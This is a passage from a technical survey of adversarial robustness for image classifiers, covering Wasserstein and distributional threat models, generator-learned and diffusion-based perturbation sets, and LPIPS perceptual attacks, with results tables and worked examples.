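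A simpler method adds Laplace noise directly to the pixels. Moving a unit of mass changes two pixels, so the L1 distance between two images is at most twice their Wasserstein distance, and an L1 certificate can be converted into a Wasserstein one. On MNIST, the best median certified radius was 0.0062 with this method and 0.0132 with noise on the flows. The conversion accounts for only a factor of √2, and the rest comes from higher accuracy on the noisy copies, because flow noise subtracts from one pixel what it adds to its neighbor. In a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, independent pixel noise gives the total brightness a variance of 100σ². With flow noise, only flows across the 40 pixel borders around the patch change the total, so the variance is 40σ².

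The table shows the settings with the largest median certified radius, meaning the radius within which at least half of the test images have a correct and certified label.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Accuracy of the smoothed classifier | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 97.98% | 0.0132 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 77.57% | 0.000223 |

These radii, on Wong and colleagues' scale, are very small. The MNIST radius covers a shift of 1/76 of a pixel, and the CIFAR-10 radius covers a shift of about 1/4,500 of a pixel. In a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, the certificate covers one colour value falling by about 0.34 and its neighbour rising by the same amount, or an equivalent set of smaller moves. Adding more noise did not help, because accuracy on the noisy copies fell too fast.

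The smoothed MNIST classifier withstood Wong and colleagues' attack up to a median radius about a hundred times larger than the certified one. Levine and Feizi took this gap as a reason to improve both certificates and attacks. The attack used only a fraction of its budget, so its weakness probably explains much of the gap.

### Work since 2020

Research on Wasserstein balls around single inputs appears thin after these papers, and especially after 2023. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, carried the idea over to electrocardiograms, which record a heart's electrical activity over time. In one dimension, the distance needs no linear program. If u and v are two signals with the same total, then

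W(u, v) = Σᵢ |(u₁ + … + uᵢ) − (v₁ + … + vᵢ)|,

because the difference between the running totals at step i is the mass that has to cross from step i to step i + 1. This formula is differentiable, so Wang and colleagues bring a signal back into the ball by gradient descent on the distance itself. The method finds a point inside the ball but not necessarily the nearest one.

They also clip the signal to an L-infinity ball before each of these projections. Loosening the L-infinity limit made the attack more successful up to a point. Loosening it further didn't help, and on two of the three datasets in the main test it made the attack worse, so the search was again the weak part. Wasserstein smoothing recovered some accuracy on these signals but was still limited in many cases.

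Two other papers with similar titles, *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), limit a distance between whole datasets rather than the movement of mass within one image.

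## Wasserstein distance between data distributions

A Wasserstein distance can also compare two collections of images. The mass is then probability instead of brightness, and it moves between images instead of between pixels. Papers use "Wasserstein robustness" for both ideas, so a reader has to check whether the mass moves between pixels, which gives a set around a single image, or between images, which gives a set around a data distribution. In the second case, the radius has the units of an image norm, such as 8/255 in L-infinity.

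Take a test set of N labelled images and give each a probability of 1/N. Call this distribution P. The attacker replaces it with another distribution Q, and the model has to classify images drawn from Q. Moving probability from (x, y) to (x′, y′) costs ‖x′ − x‖ if the labels agree and is infinitely expensive otherwise, so every image keeps its label. The distance has an order p, which is a separate choice from the norm between images:

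- for finite p, W_p(P, Q) = minimum over transport plans of (average of ‖x′ − x‖ᵖ)^(1/p);
- for infinite p, W_∞(P, Q) = minimum over transport plans of the largest distance that any probability moves.

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model against the worst distribution in such a ball:

minimise over θ the maximum, over all Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε, of the average of L(θ, x′, y) under Q.

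### Infinite order gives back the norm ball

With p = ∞, this objective is the ordinary min-max objective of adversarial training. The argument has four steps.

1. If W_∞(P, Q) ≤ ε, some plan turns P into Q without moving any probability further than ε. All the probability that starts at xᵢ therefore ends inside the norm ball of radius ε around xᵢ, with label yᵢ.
2. The average loss of the probability from xᵢ is then at most the maximum of L(θ, x′, yᵢ) over that ball.
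3. The attacker can reach this maximum by moving all of xᵢ's probability to the worst point in the ball.
4. No limit connects one image to another, so the attacker can do this for every image at once. The worst average loss is the average of the separate maxima.

PGD inside an L-infinity ball is therefore already a distributional attack of infinite order. Only a finite order changes the threat model.

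### A budget shared between images

A Wasserstein bound of finite order limits only the average movement across images, so the attacker can leave misclassified images alone, move easily fooled images slightly, and use the remaining movement on images that are harder to fool.

Suppose the data consist of two correctly classified images, A and B, each with probability ½. A is 0.02 from its nearest misclassified input, B is 0.04 from its nearest, and the radius is 0.03.

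| Order | Limit | Best attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | each movement at most 0.03 | move A | 50% |
| 2 | average squared movement at most 0.0009 | move A and 7/8 of B's probability | 6.25% |
| 1 | average movement at most 0.03 | move A and B | 0% |

At order 2, moving A uses ½ × 0.02² = 0.0002 of the budget and leaves 0.0007. Moving all of B would use 0.0008, so the attacker can move only seven eighths of B's mass, which means altering B seven times out of eight.

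The best attack starts with the images that need the smallest perturbation to fool and stops when it has used up the total perturbation allowed. It therefore fools every image whose nearest error lies within some distance t, with at most one image split as B is here. Accuracy at a finite order is thus almost the same as ordinary robust accuracy at a larger radius t, which depends on the model. A curve of ordinary robust accuracy against radius already contains this information.

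A shared budget also permits extreme changes to a few images. With 10,000 test images and an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the total squared budget at order 2 is 10,000 × (8/255)², or 9.8. No image can move further than 1, so the attacker can replace nine images with anything. At order 1, the attacker can replace 313. The replacements keep their old labels, so even a perfect classifier would then lose about three percentage points of accuracy.

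### A price on distance

Searching over all distributions in a ball is usually intractable for a neural network. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the limit with a price γ on squared L2 distance. Their method minimises the average over the training data of

φ(x, y) = maximum over x′ of [L(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖₂²].

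Each image now has its own maximisation, but the shared penalty γ still determines how movement is divided among the images. If the loss is roughly linear near x with gradient g, the best move is g/(2γ), so images with steeper losses move further.

The same quantity gives a certificate. By definition, L(θ, x′, y) is at most φ(x, y) + γ‖x′ − x‖₂² for every x′. Averaging this over any plan whose average squared distance is at most ρ gives

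average loss under Q ≤ γρ + average of φ.

If γ = 2, ρ = 0.05 and φ averages 0.10, the average loss cannot exceed 0.20 for any such Q. The bound also covers an ordinary L2 ball of radius √0.05, or about 0.22, because moving every image by up to that distance produces one such Q.

The bound is valid only if the program finds the true maximum in φ, since a local maximum could make the bound too low. Sinha and colleagues show that the true maximum is easy to find when the loss is smooth and γ is large. If the gradient with respect to the pixels changes by at most L per unit of distance, any γ above L gives the bracket a single peak, which gradient ascent can reach. But a large γ keeps the movements small, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate robustness. The guarantee also excludes networks built from ReLU units, the common function max(0, t), because their loss has kinks and finding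 the worst change is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues used a smoother function instead. In their MNIST experiment, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images.

All five training methods they compared on MNIST had at least 99% clean accuracy. Their method withstood small L2 and L-infinity attacks best but did worse than other adversarial training methods at large radii, where it also has no guarantee. Training with it took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as with other adversarial methods.

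The certificate limits the average loss, but a model with a lower loss can have a higher error rate. Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.20 and each other label about 0.09. Its prediction is correct, but its cross-entropy loss is 1.61. A model that gives the correct label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51 makes an error with a loss of only 0.71. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* proves that a model with nearly 100% robust error can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than one with no robust error. A low enough loss still limits the error rate, because each error has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or 0.69. The loss bound of 0.20 above therefore allows an error rate of at most 29%.

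### Distributional attacks

Papers that trained models against distributional threats long continued to test them with ordinary attacks on separate images. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* introduced a gradient attack for the shared budget in 2023. For order 2 with L-infinity distance between images, it moves an image with gradient g by

ε · sign(g) · ‖g‖₁/Υ, where Υ is the square root of the average of ‖g‖₁² over the data.

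If two images have gradients with L1 norms of 1 and 3, Υ is √5, so the first moves by 0.45ε and the second by 1.34ε. This raises the average loss by about 2.24ε, compared with 2ε if both move equally. At infinite order, every image moves by ε and the attack becomes FGSM or, with many steps, PGD. The attack also needs a loss that stays constant once an image is misclassified. Otherwise it would keep perturbing images that are already misclassified, leaving less of the allowed perturbation for the others.

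This rule perturbs images with steep losses the most, but these are not always the easiest to fool. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* splits the problem into two stages. The first stage looks for a nearby misclassified point for each image. It follows the gradient towards each of the most likely wrong labels until the prediction changes, then repeatedly halves the last step to find an error close to the boundary. The second stage solves a linear program with one shared budget to decide how much probability to move to each of these points, maximising the error rate rather than a loss.

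The table shows the accuracy of one ResNet-18 network per dataset under L-infinity distance. The radius is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Clean | Order ∞, AutoAttack | Order 2, 2023 attack | Order 2, two stages | Order 1, lowest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 46.71% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 14.52% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
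| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 15.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

The new search gave the lowest accuracy at order 2 on all 18 models tested. Both stages contributed to the gain. On CIFAR-10, using the 2023 attack to supply the candidate points and then optimising the weights gave 31.42% accuracy. Part of that improvement came from adding points found at four times the radius and moving misclassified points closer to the original inputs. At infinite order, optimising the weights changed accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points, as expected from the equivalence with norm balls.

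AutoAttack was the strongest attack at infinite order but not at order 2, where its points gave 34.96% on CIFAR-10. Most of its component attacks search for any error inside the ball, but when images share a budget, the nearest error is better because it uses the least of that budget. As described, the two-stage search does not keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so some altered images may be invalid.

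### Distributional training

Bai, He and colleagues adapted TRADES to order 2 in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Because Υ depends on the whole training set and changes as the network changes, they estimated it from a random tenth of the images and gave each batch a share of the budget according to its gradients. They applied the method to five CIFAR-10 networks that were already robust to L-infinity changes, training each for at most 20 more passes over the original images. The table shows accuracy before and after this training, at a radius of 8/255.

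| Original training data | Clean | Order ∞ | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2019) | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| CIFAR-10 only (2024) | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Extra photographs (2020) | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 passes (2023) | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
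| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 passes (2023) | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

Every network gained accuracy at order 2 but lost clean accuracy, and the three trained on extra data also lost accuracy at infinite order. Bai and colleagues attribute this last loss to the additional training, which used only the original images. They suggest training from scratch against both threats, which would take much more computation.

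The gains also depend on the settings. Each row shows the best of several configurations, and for the network trained on extra photographs, only one of the eight configurations raised accuracy at order 2. Bai and colleagues measured these accuracies with 20 steps of the 2023 attack, which they also based their training on. On the CIFAR-10 network in the earlier table, that attack left accuracy more than 20 points higher than the two-stage attack did. The accuracies after training could be similarly inflated, so the improvement still needs to be tested against the two-stage attack.

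### From the training sample to the population

A model that does well on the worst distribution near its training sample could still do badly near the true population. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, bound this difference. If the loss always lies between 0 and β, the lowest worst-case loss achievable on n samples differs from its population value, in either direction, by 2Dₙ + s or more with probability at most

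exp(−2s²n/β²).

With β = 1, n = 50,000 and s = 0.01, this probability is about 0.00005. The term Dₙ measures how varied the available models are, and for a fixed class of models it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Unlike some earlier bounds, this one does not get worse as the radius shrinks, and it still tends to zero when the radius stays fixed.

The bound applies to losses that change at a limited rate with the input. It also covers soft limits, under which changes to an image carry no penalty within a norm ball and an increasing penalty outside it. An infinite penalty outside the ball gives the ordinary norm ball.

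Dₙ equals 12/√n times an integral that, by the usual estimates, grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters trained on 50,000 images, Dₙ is above 40, while the loss can't exceed 1. Birrell and Shen show that robust training adds little to the statistical error of ordinary training, but their bound does not guarantee a useful level of robustness for a network of that size.

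### When the model fits

A distribution ball is a good choice when the population drifts. If a hospital replaces its scanner, some images will change more than others, and an engineer may be able to estimate the average change but not the largest. A distribution ball also suits an attacker who has limited total effort and can choose which inputs to alter, such as a fraudster who pays for each alteration and needs as many successes as possible.

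Labels cannot change, so every class keeps its share of the data, and the ball excludes drift in which one disease becomes more common. Birrell and Shen also analyse a larger set that includes this kind of drift by letting the frequency of each input change before the inputs move.

The choice of distance between images also matters. Under L-infinity distance, an image with the white square shifted by one pixel is still at distance 1 from the original. In a Wasserstein ball of order 2 and radius 8/255, the attacker can therefore shift such a square in only about 0.1% of the images. A slightly displaced camera shifts the square in every image, so the resulting distribution lies far outside the ball.

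A finite order is the wrong choice when the limit applies to each input separately, for example when a person inspects every image and would reject any visible change. It also can't guarantee anything to an individual user, because average accuracy can be high even if an attacker uses the whole budget on that user's image.

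## Perturbation sets learned from pairs of images

No simple formula turns a photograph of a sunny street into one of the same street in snow, or shows how a room would look with the lamp moved. It is much easier to collect examples by photographing the same scene twice. Wong and Kolter use such pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is the changed version of x, to train a generator. This is a neural network g that takes an image and a list of numbers, the latent code z, and outputs a changed image. The perturbation set contains everything the generator produces from codes inside a ball:

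S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε}.

The code has the same role as the angle and the two shifts in the rotation set, except that training determines what each number does.

### How the generator learns

Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

- The encoder sees both images of a pair and returns a normal distribution over codes that describe how x̃ differs from x. Its mean is μ(x, x̃) and its standard deviation σ(x, x̃).
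- The prior network sees only x and returns a normal distribution over the codes to expect for that image, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x).
- The decoder is the generator g.

Training draws a code z from the encoder's distribution and, apart from constants and weights, minimises the average of

½‖g(z, x) − x̃‖₂² + KL(encoder's distribution, prior distribution).

The first term trains the decoder to reproduce the changed image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It keeps the codes of real changes close to those the prior network predicts. Without it, the codes of real changes could lie anywhere, and a ball of moderate size might not contain them.

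An attacker needs only the prior network and the decoder. The ball is centred on the prior mean and scaled by the prior standard deviation, so z = μ(x) + σ(x)u with ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε. PGD can search over u as in any L2 ball, but each gradient must pass through the decoder as well as the classifier.

To choose ε, Wong and Kolter encode pairs that they kept out of training and measure how far each code lies from the centre:

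‖(μ(x, x̃) − μ(x))/σ(x)‖₂.

The largest of these distances gives the full radius, and a percentile gives a smaller one. Suppose only brightness changes and the code u is a single number, with g(u, x) = (0.8 − 0.1u)x. Five changed images with 90%, 85%, 80%, 70% and 50% of the original brightness have codes of −1, −0.5, 0, 1 and 3. The median distance from the centre is 1, and a ball of that radius covers brightness from 70% to 90%, which leaves out the original image. The largest distance is 3, and a ball of that radius covers 50% to 110%, which includes images brighter than the original even though none of the five changed images is.

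### Two tests of a learned set

A learned set needs checking against real changes. Wong and Kolter define two properties for this, each with its own threshold δ:

- Necessary subset: S(x) contains some x′ with d(x′, x̃) ≤ δ, where d is a distance such as the mean squared error. The smallest such distance is the approximation error.
- Sufficient likelihood: if u comes at random from the part of a standard normal distribution inside the ball, the average probability density that the decoder assigns to x̃ is at least δ. In practice they report the expected squared error between x̃ and a random member of the set.

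An attack needs the necessary-subset property, because without it the set leaves out real changes. Random data augmentation benefits from sufficient likelihood, because real changes then appear often among the samples.

Two theorems connect these properties to the training loss. Suppose that for a given pair, the squared error ‖g(z, x) − x̃‖₂² averages at most e over the encoder's codes, and that the KL divergence in the i-th number of the code is at most Kᵢ/2. Let r be the radius that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. The first theorem states that some code with

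‖u‖₂ ≤ Br + √(ΣKᵢ)

gives an image whose squared distance from x̃ is at most e/(1 − α). B depends on the Kᵢ and equals 1 when they are all zero. The core of the proof is an averaging argument. If every code in a region holding half of the encoder's probability had an error above 2e, the average error would exceed e. The second theorem bounds the average squared error over random codes within radius r by He/(1 − α), where H grows exponentially with the Kᵢ and also depends exponentially on r.

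Both theorems assume normal distributions and a loss that is already low for the given pair, so they do not show that the generator will work on new images. The bounds are also loose. In the CIFAR-10 model below, the code has about 500 numbers, which makes r about 22 for α = ½. The average KL divergence of 69 makes √(ΣKᵢ) about 12. The first theorem then guarantees a good code only within a radius of 34 or more, but the full radius in the experiment is 28. The evidence for the set therefore comes from measured errors.

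Neither property limits what else the set contains. For example, the set of all possible images has zero approximation error. If 1% of codes produce an image of another class, the average likelihood falls by only about 1%, but an attacker needs just one such code. The average loss can also be low even when the error is large at some points. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error function with a narrow spike. If the spike is 10 high and 0.02 wide, the function's average under a standard normal distribution is only about 0.04.

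They also measure the largest error an attack can find inside the set. This error can be large even when the set contains no unwanted images, because a set that correctly includes many rotations must contain images far from any particular one. The table gives squared errors averaged over pixels.

| Data and changes | Approximation error | Expected error | Largest error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation, scaling and placement | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
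| CIFAR-10: 12 corruptions | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Photographed scenes: 25 lighting conditions | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 corresponds to about 0.07 per value, or 18/255. The best match in S(x) for a real corrupted image typically differs from it by more than twice the usual L-infinity radius. A classifier could therefore be right on every member of S(x) and still fail on the real image.

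On MNIST, one changed copy of each digit gave about the same approximation error as an unlimited supply of changed copies. But MNIST rotations have only a few parameters, so this result is only weak evidence of how many pairs weather or lighting changes would need.

### Image corruptions

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 12 simulated corruptions at their highest severity, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Each of the roughly 50,000 training images had a version with each corruption. Wong and Kolter tested at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the encoded corruptions.

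| Training | Clean | 12 corruptions | 3 new corruptions | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random generator outputs | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, using the generator | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
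| Adversarial, L2 | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

At radius 3.9, training on random generator outputs gave most of the benefit of adversarial training. Adversarial training was clearly better only at radius 10.2. Training on the corrupted images gave 37.2% at radius 3.9, less than either norm-ball network, though neither had trained on the corruptions.

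The three columns on the right favour the networks trained with the generator, because the same generator produces the test attacks. The columns for fixed corruptions don't have this problem, and there adversarial training with the generator beat training on the corrupted images by 2.6 points on the 12 familiar corruptions and 4.9 points on the three new ones. These gains don't measure the worst case, because the corruptions are fixed.

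The percentile also affects which corruptions the test covers, because different corruptions lie at different distances from the centre of the latent ball. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out snow, frost, fog, glass blur and elastic distortion. The 66.1% at radius 3.9 is therefore no evidence about snow, although half of all the encoded corruptions lie within that radius.

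Results were also best when x was always the clean photograph. Pairing two corrupted versions, or mixing clean and corrupted ones, raised the average KL divergence from 69 to between 160 and 183.

### Certificates in latent space

Randomized smoothing works in latent space if the noise is added to the latent code instead of the pixels. With noise of standard deviation 3.19, Wong and Kolter's classifier had 86.7% clean accuracy. They certified 39.4% of test images at radius 3.9 and none at 10.2, where a certificate would have required all 10,000 noisy copies of an image to receive the same label.

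These certificates cover only changes that the generator can make. They also guarantee only that the majority label for g(u + noise, x) stays the same for every u in the certified ball, whereas a deployed classifier receives the image x′ = g(u, x) without x or u. It can compute g(noise, x′), but this need not equal g(u + noise, x), because training does not ensure that two successive changes equal one change with the summed code. Smoothing over rotations has a similar problem, but the discrepancy there has a known bound, which a learned generator does not provide.

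### Lighting

For lighting, Wong and Kolter used about 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. No condition counts as the original, so they trained on random pairs from the same scene. The classifier labeled every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. The radii in the table are the 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles.

| Training | Photographed lighting | Radius 7.35 | Radius 8.81 | Radius 17 |
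|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting angle | 37.2% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 14.9% |
| On all the photographs | 45.2% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 27.1% |
| On random generator outputs | 41.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Adversarial, using the generator | 41.7% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.4% |

Compared with training on the photographs, adversarial training gained 8.3 points at the largest radius but lost 3.5 points on real lighting. The loss matters more for a user who expects ordinary lighting, because the gain matters only if an attacker controls the lights and the generator imitates them well. At radius 17, some attacks cast shadows so dark that they obscure the objects, so a person might not be able to name the material either. Smoothing gave 30.7% accuracy on photographed lighting and 12.4% certified accuracy at radius 7.35.

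### Learning without pairs

Pairs are often unavailable, since few people photograph the same street sign in both clear weather and snow. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, instead use two collections of unpaired images, such as signs in clear weather and signs in snow. Their generator G(x, δ) takes a clear image x and a code δ, and its outputs should have the same distribution as the snowy images. They use an existing image-translation system that separates an image's content from its conditions. The system includes a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones and the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real.

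Matching distributions is a weaker requirement than matching pairs. If stop signs and yield signs are equally common, a generator that swaps them while adding snow can match the snowy collection perfectly. Separating content from conditions is meant to prevent this, but no theorem guarantees that it does.

Robey and colleagues compare three ways of training a classifier with the generator: using several random codes for each image, keeping only the random codes with the highest loss, and using gradients to search for a code with high loss. The random methods usually did better than the gradient search. In one test, increasing the gradient search from one step to five lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 75.6%, while trying 20 random codes instead of one raised it from 81.2% to 83.2%. Their codes have only two to eight numbers, and random search also beat gradients on the rotation set, which has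 three parameters.

Their most informative test used traffic signs with conditions graded from 0 to 5. The generator learned from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, and they then tested the classifier at level 5. The two comparison methods had labelled images from levels 0 and 2. The table gives accuracy at level 5.

| Condition | Ordinary training | L-infinity adversarial training | Training with the generator |
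|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

These test images don't come from the generator, so the gains are better evidence of how the classifier handles changed conditions than a score over S(x) would be. However, the gains are in average accuracy and don't show how the classifier would do against the worst code.

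The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. A generator trained on ten classes raised accuracy on 50 others from 26.9% to 53.0% under changed brightness and from 8.7% to 24.6% in fog. AugMix, a competing method that adds random distortions during training, reached 29.1% in fog but only 0.6% to 1.1% under snow, contrast and brightness changes. Guessing among 50 classes would give 2%, so something probably went wrong with AugMix in those three tests.

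The classifier's accuracy depends on how long the generator is trained and on which images. After ten training steps, the generator produced random noise, and a classifier trained with it did no better than an ordinary one. Accuracy rose as the generator trained for longer. For signs in snow, ordinary training gave 52.0% accuracy, using a generator trained on ImageNet photographs raised this to 62.2%, and using one trained on the signs themselves raised it to 74.5%. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that a learned generator is not guaranteed to reflect natural conditions accurately.

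Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, need no examples of the change at all. They use StyleGAN, an image generator whose code has separate parts for coarse features, such as a face's pose, and fine ones, such as its colours. If x has coarse code c, the set is

S(x) = {g(c, f) : f is any permitted fine code}.

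The attack first searches for a code that reproduces x, using both pixel differences and a learned measure of similarity. It then tries five random fine codes and improves each with gradients.

Adversarial training helps when some conditions are rare in the generator's training data. In a test with coloured digits, 99.9% of the generator's digits were red, while the classifier had to handle red, green and blue equally. Training on random fine codes gave 53.6% accuracy, and training on the worst codes found gave 85.0%. When the colours were evenly distributed, random codes did slightly better, at 88.6% against 85.1%. On photographs of faces, adversarial training raised the accuracy of a smile detector from 90.2% to 92.3%.

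The method assumes that the fine code doesn't affect the correct label. Changing the code can add make-up to a face, which is harmless for detecting smiles but changes the label if the task is to detect make-up. Wong and Kolter also object that it is hard to tell in advance which changes such a set will contain. A collection of pairs at least shows the intended change.

### Attacks with diffusion models

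Many newer attacks use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at each step. According to *VENOM* (2025), attacks based on GANs produced poor images and had low success rates on large datasets such as ImageNet. At each denoising step, *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses the classifier's gradient to move the partly formed image towards the attacker's target label, then blends the result with a reference image from the diffusion process.

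Other attacks search for a latent code that makes the diffusion model produce a misclassified image. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) describes a conflict between fooling the classifier and keeping the image visually consistent with the original, and handles the two goals in separate stages.

Most of this work describes attacks without defining a perturbation set. *VENOM* counts an image as adversarial if people find it realistic and the classifier labels it differently from a person. This definition has no original image or radius, so a success rate can't be converted into robust accuracy over S(x). Verifying a success also takes human judgement, because the generator may have changed what the picture shows. A tester could define a set by limiting how far the latent code moves from the code of x. That set would need the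 same checks as Wong and Kolter's, including how closely it reproduces real changes.

### From the generator to the camera

Even a perfect score over a learned set shows only how the classifier handles the generator's images. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compares ordinary classifiers with concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable features and then use them to choose a label. With smoothing in latent space, the ordinary classifier generally had larger certified radii on a dataset of bird photographs, but the paper limits this result to "generator-native inputs". On an easier dataset, both kinds of model kept 100% accuracy at every noise level, so the test could not distinguish between them.

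Latent radii from different generators are not comparable either. Doubling every latent code and having the decoder halve it again leaves the generated images unchanged but doubles every radius. Anyone reporting robustness at radius 10 therefore has to identify the generator and describe which real changes that radius covers.

One way to allow for modelling errors is to certify a margin around the modelled change. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to describe changes in colour, style, texture or background. It certifies the range over which the prediction stays the same and includes a budget for misalignment. According to the paper, such changes have no standard quantitative ground truth, so choosing the budget requires judgement.

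For Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 generator, a margin in pixel space would have to be large, because the mean squared error of 0.005 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 3.9 on the same assumption about pixel values. That is nearly eight times the usual radius of 0.5. Held-out photographs are a more practical check, but they cover only the conditions someone thought to photograph. If all the pairs were taken under white light, neither the generator nor the held-out pairs can be used to test how the classifier responds to a coloured lamp.

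## Perceptual and label-aware distances

A learned generator needs examples of every kind of change it has to cover. Another approach keeps the ball around x but replaces the norm with a distance closer to what the defender cares about. A perceptual distance estimates how different two images look to a person, while a label-aware distance estimates how far a change moves an image towards one with a different label.

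Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to approximate the set of all changes that people cannot see. Because they could not have a person judge every candidate image during an attack, they used a distance called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity; Zhang et al., 2018). Their set deliberately excludes visible changes such as stickers, even when the correct label stays the same.

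### How LPIPS compares two images

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a grid of positions, and each position holds a list of numbers called activations, which respond to features such as edges and textures. LPIPS runs both images through the same network and compares their activations:

1. At every position in every layer, scale the list of activations to L2 length 1.
2. Divide all values in a layer by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
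3. Join the results into one long vector φ(x) and compute d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

The squared distance is therefore the sum over layers of the average squared difference per position. Suppose the activations at some position change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). After scaling, they change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), a squared difference of 0.08. If this happens at a quarter of the positions in one layer and nothing else changes, the squared distance is 0.02 and d is about 0.14.

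The perturbation set contains every valid image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. If all activations are non-negative, each layer adds at most 2 to the squared distance, so with five layers d cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2. Laidlaw and colleagues used a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The network that computes φ can be the classifier under attack or a separate one, and for testing they used a separate AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier.

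### Attacks without a simple projection

PGD needs a steepest step and a projection, and LPIPS has no convenient formula for either. For a small change δ, φ changes by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of its derivatives. If g is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size, the steepest step maximises g · δ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η. The solution is

δ = η (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / ‖J(JᵀJ)⁻¹g‖₂.

For the earlier two-pixel gradient g = (3, −4) and a step size of 0.1, the L2 step was (0.06, −0.08). If φ reacts twice as strongly to the second pixel as to the first, the LPIPS step is (0.083, −0.028). The LPIPS step mostly changes the first pixel, because changes there add less to the distance.

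For a real network, J is far too large to invert. The first of Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks, perceptual PGD, approximates the step with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of JᵀJ with a vector. The set is also not convex in general, so the attack replaces exact projection with Newton's method:

x′ ← x′ − (d(x, x′) − ε + 0.01) · ∇d / ‖∇d‖₂².

If d were linear, one such move would bring the distance just below ε. In practice it takes two or three moves. The result lies inside the set but may not be the nearest point.

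Their second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), allows the search to leave the set at a price. It maximises

(highest wrong score − correct score) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever a round ends with the image outside the set. If the image is still outside after five rounds, LPA projects it back into the set. LPA is much stronger than perceptual PGD. One of the networks trained on ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet class, had 29.2% accuracy under perceptual PGD and 2.4% under LPA.

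### Testing LPIPS on people

To check whether LPIPS tracks what people see, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants an ImageNet-100 photograph and an altered version, each for one second with a quarter-second blank between them. Participants said whether the images were the same or different. They also saw identical pairs and called 4.1% of them different, which gives a baseline error rate. The study covered seven attacks at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers.

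The average LPIPS distance of an attack's images correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that participants called different. Even an untrained network gave a better correlation than L2 distance. However, these are averages over groups of images, so the correlation does not show that LPIPS ranks individual images reliably. Participants also judged whether they could see a change, not whether the correct label had changed.

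The study also served to set the strengths of different attacks so that their images were about equally noticeable. The ImageNet-100 tests below use the medium strengths.

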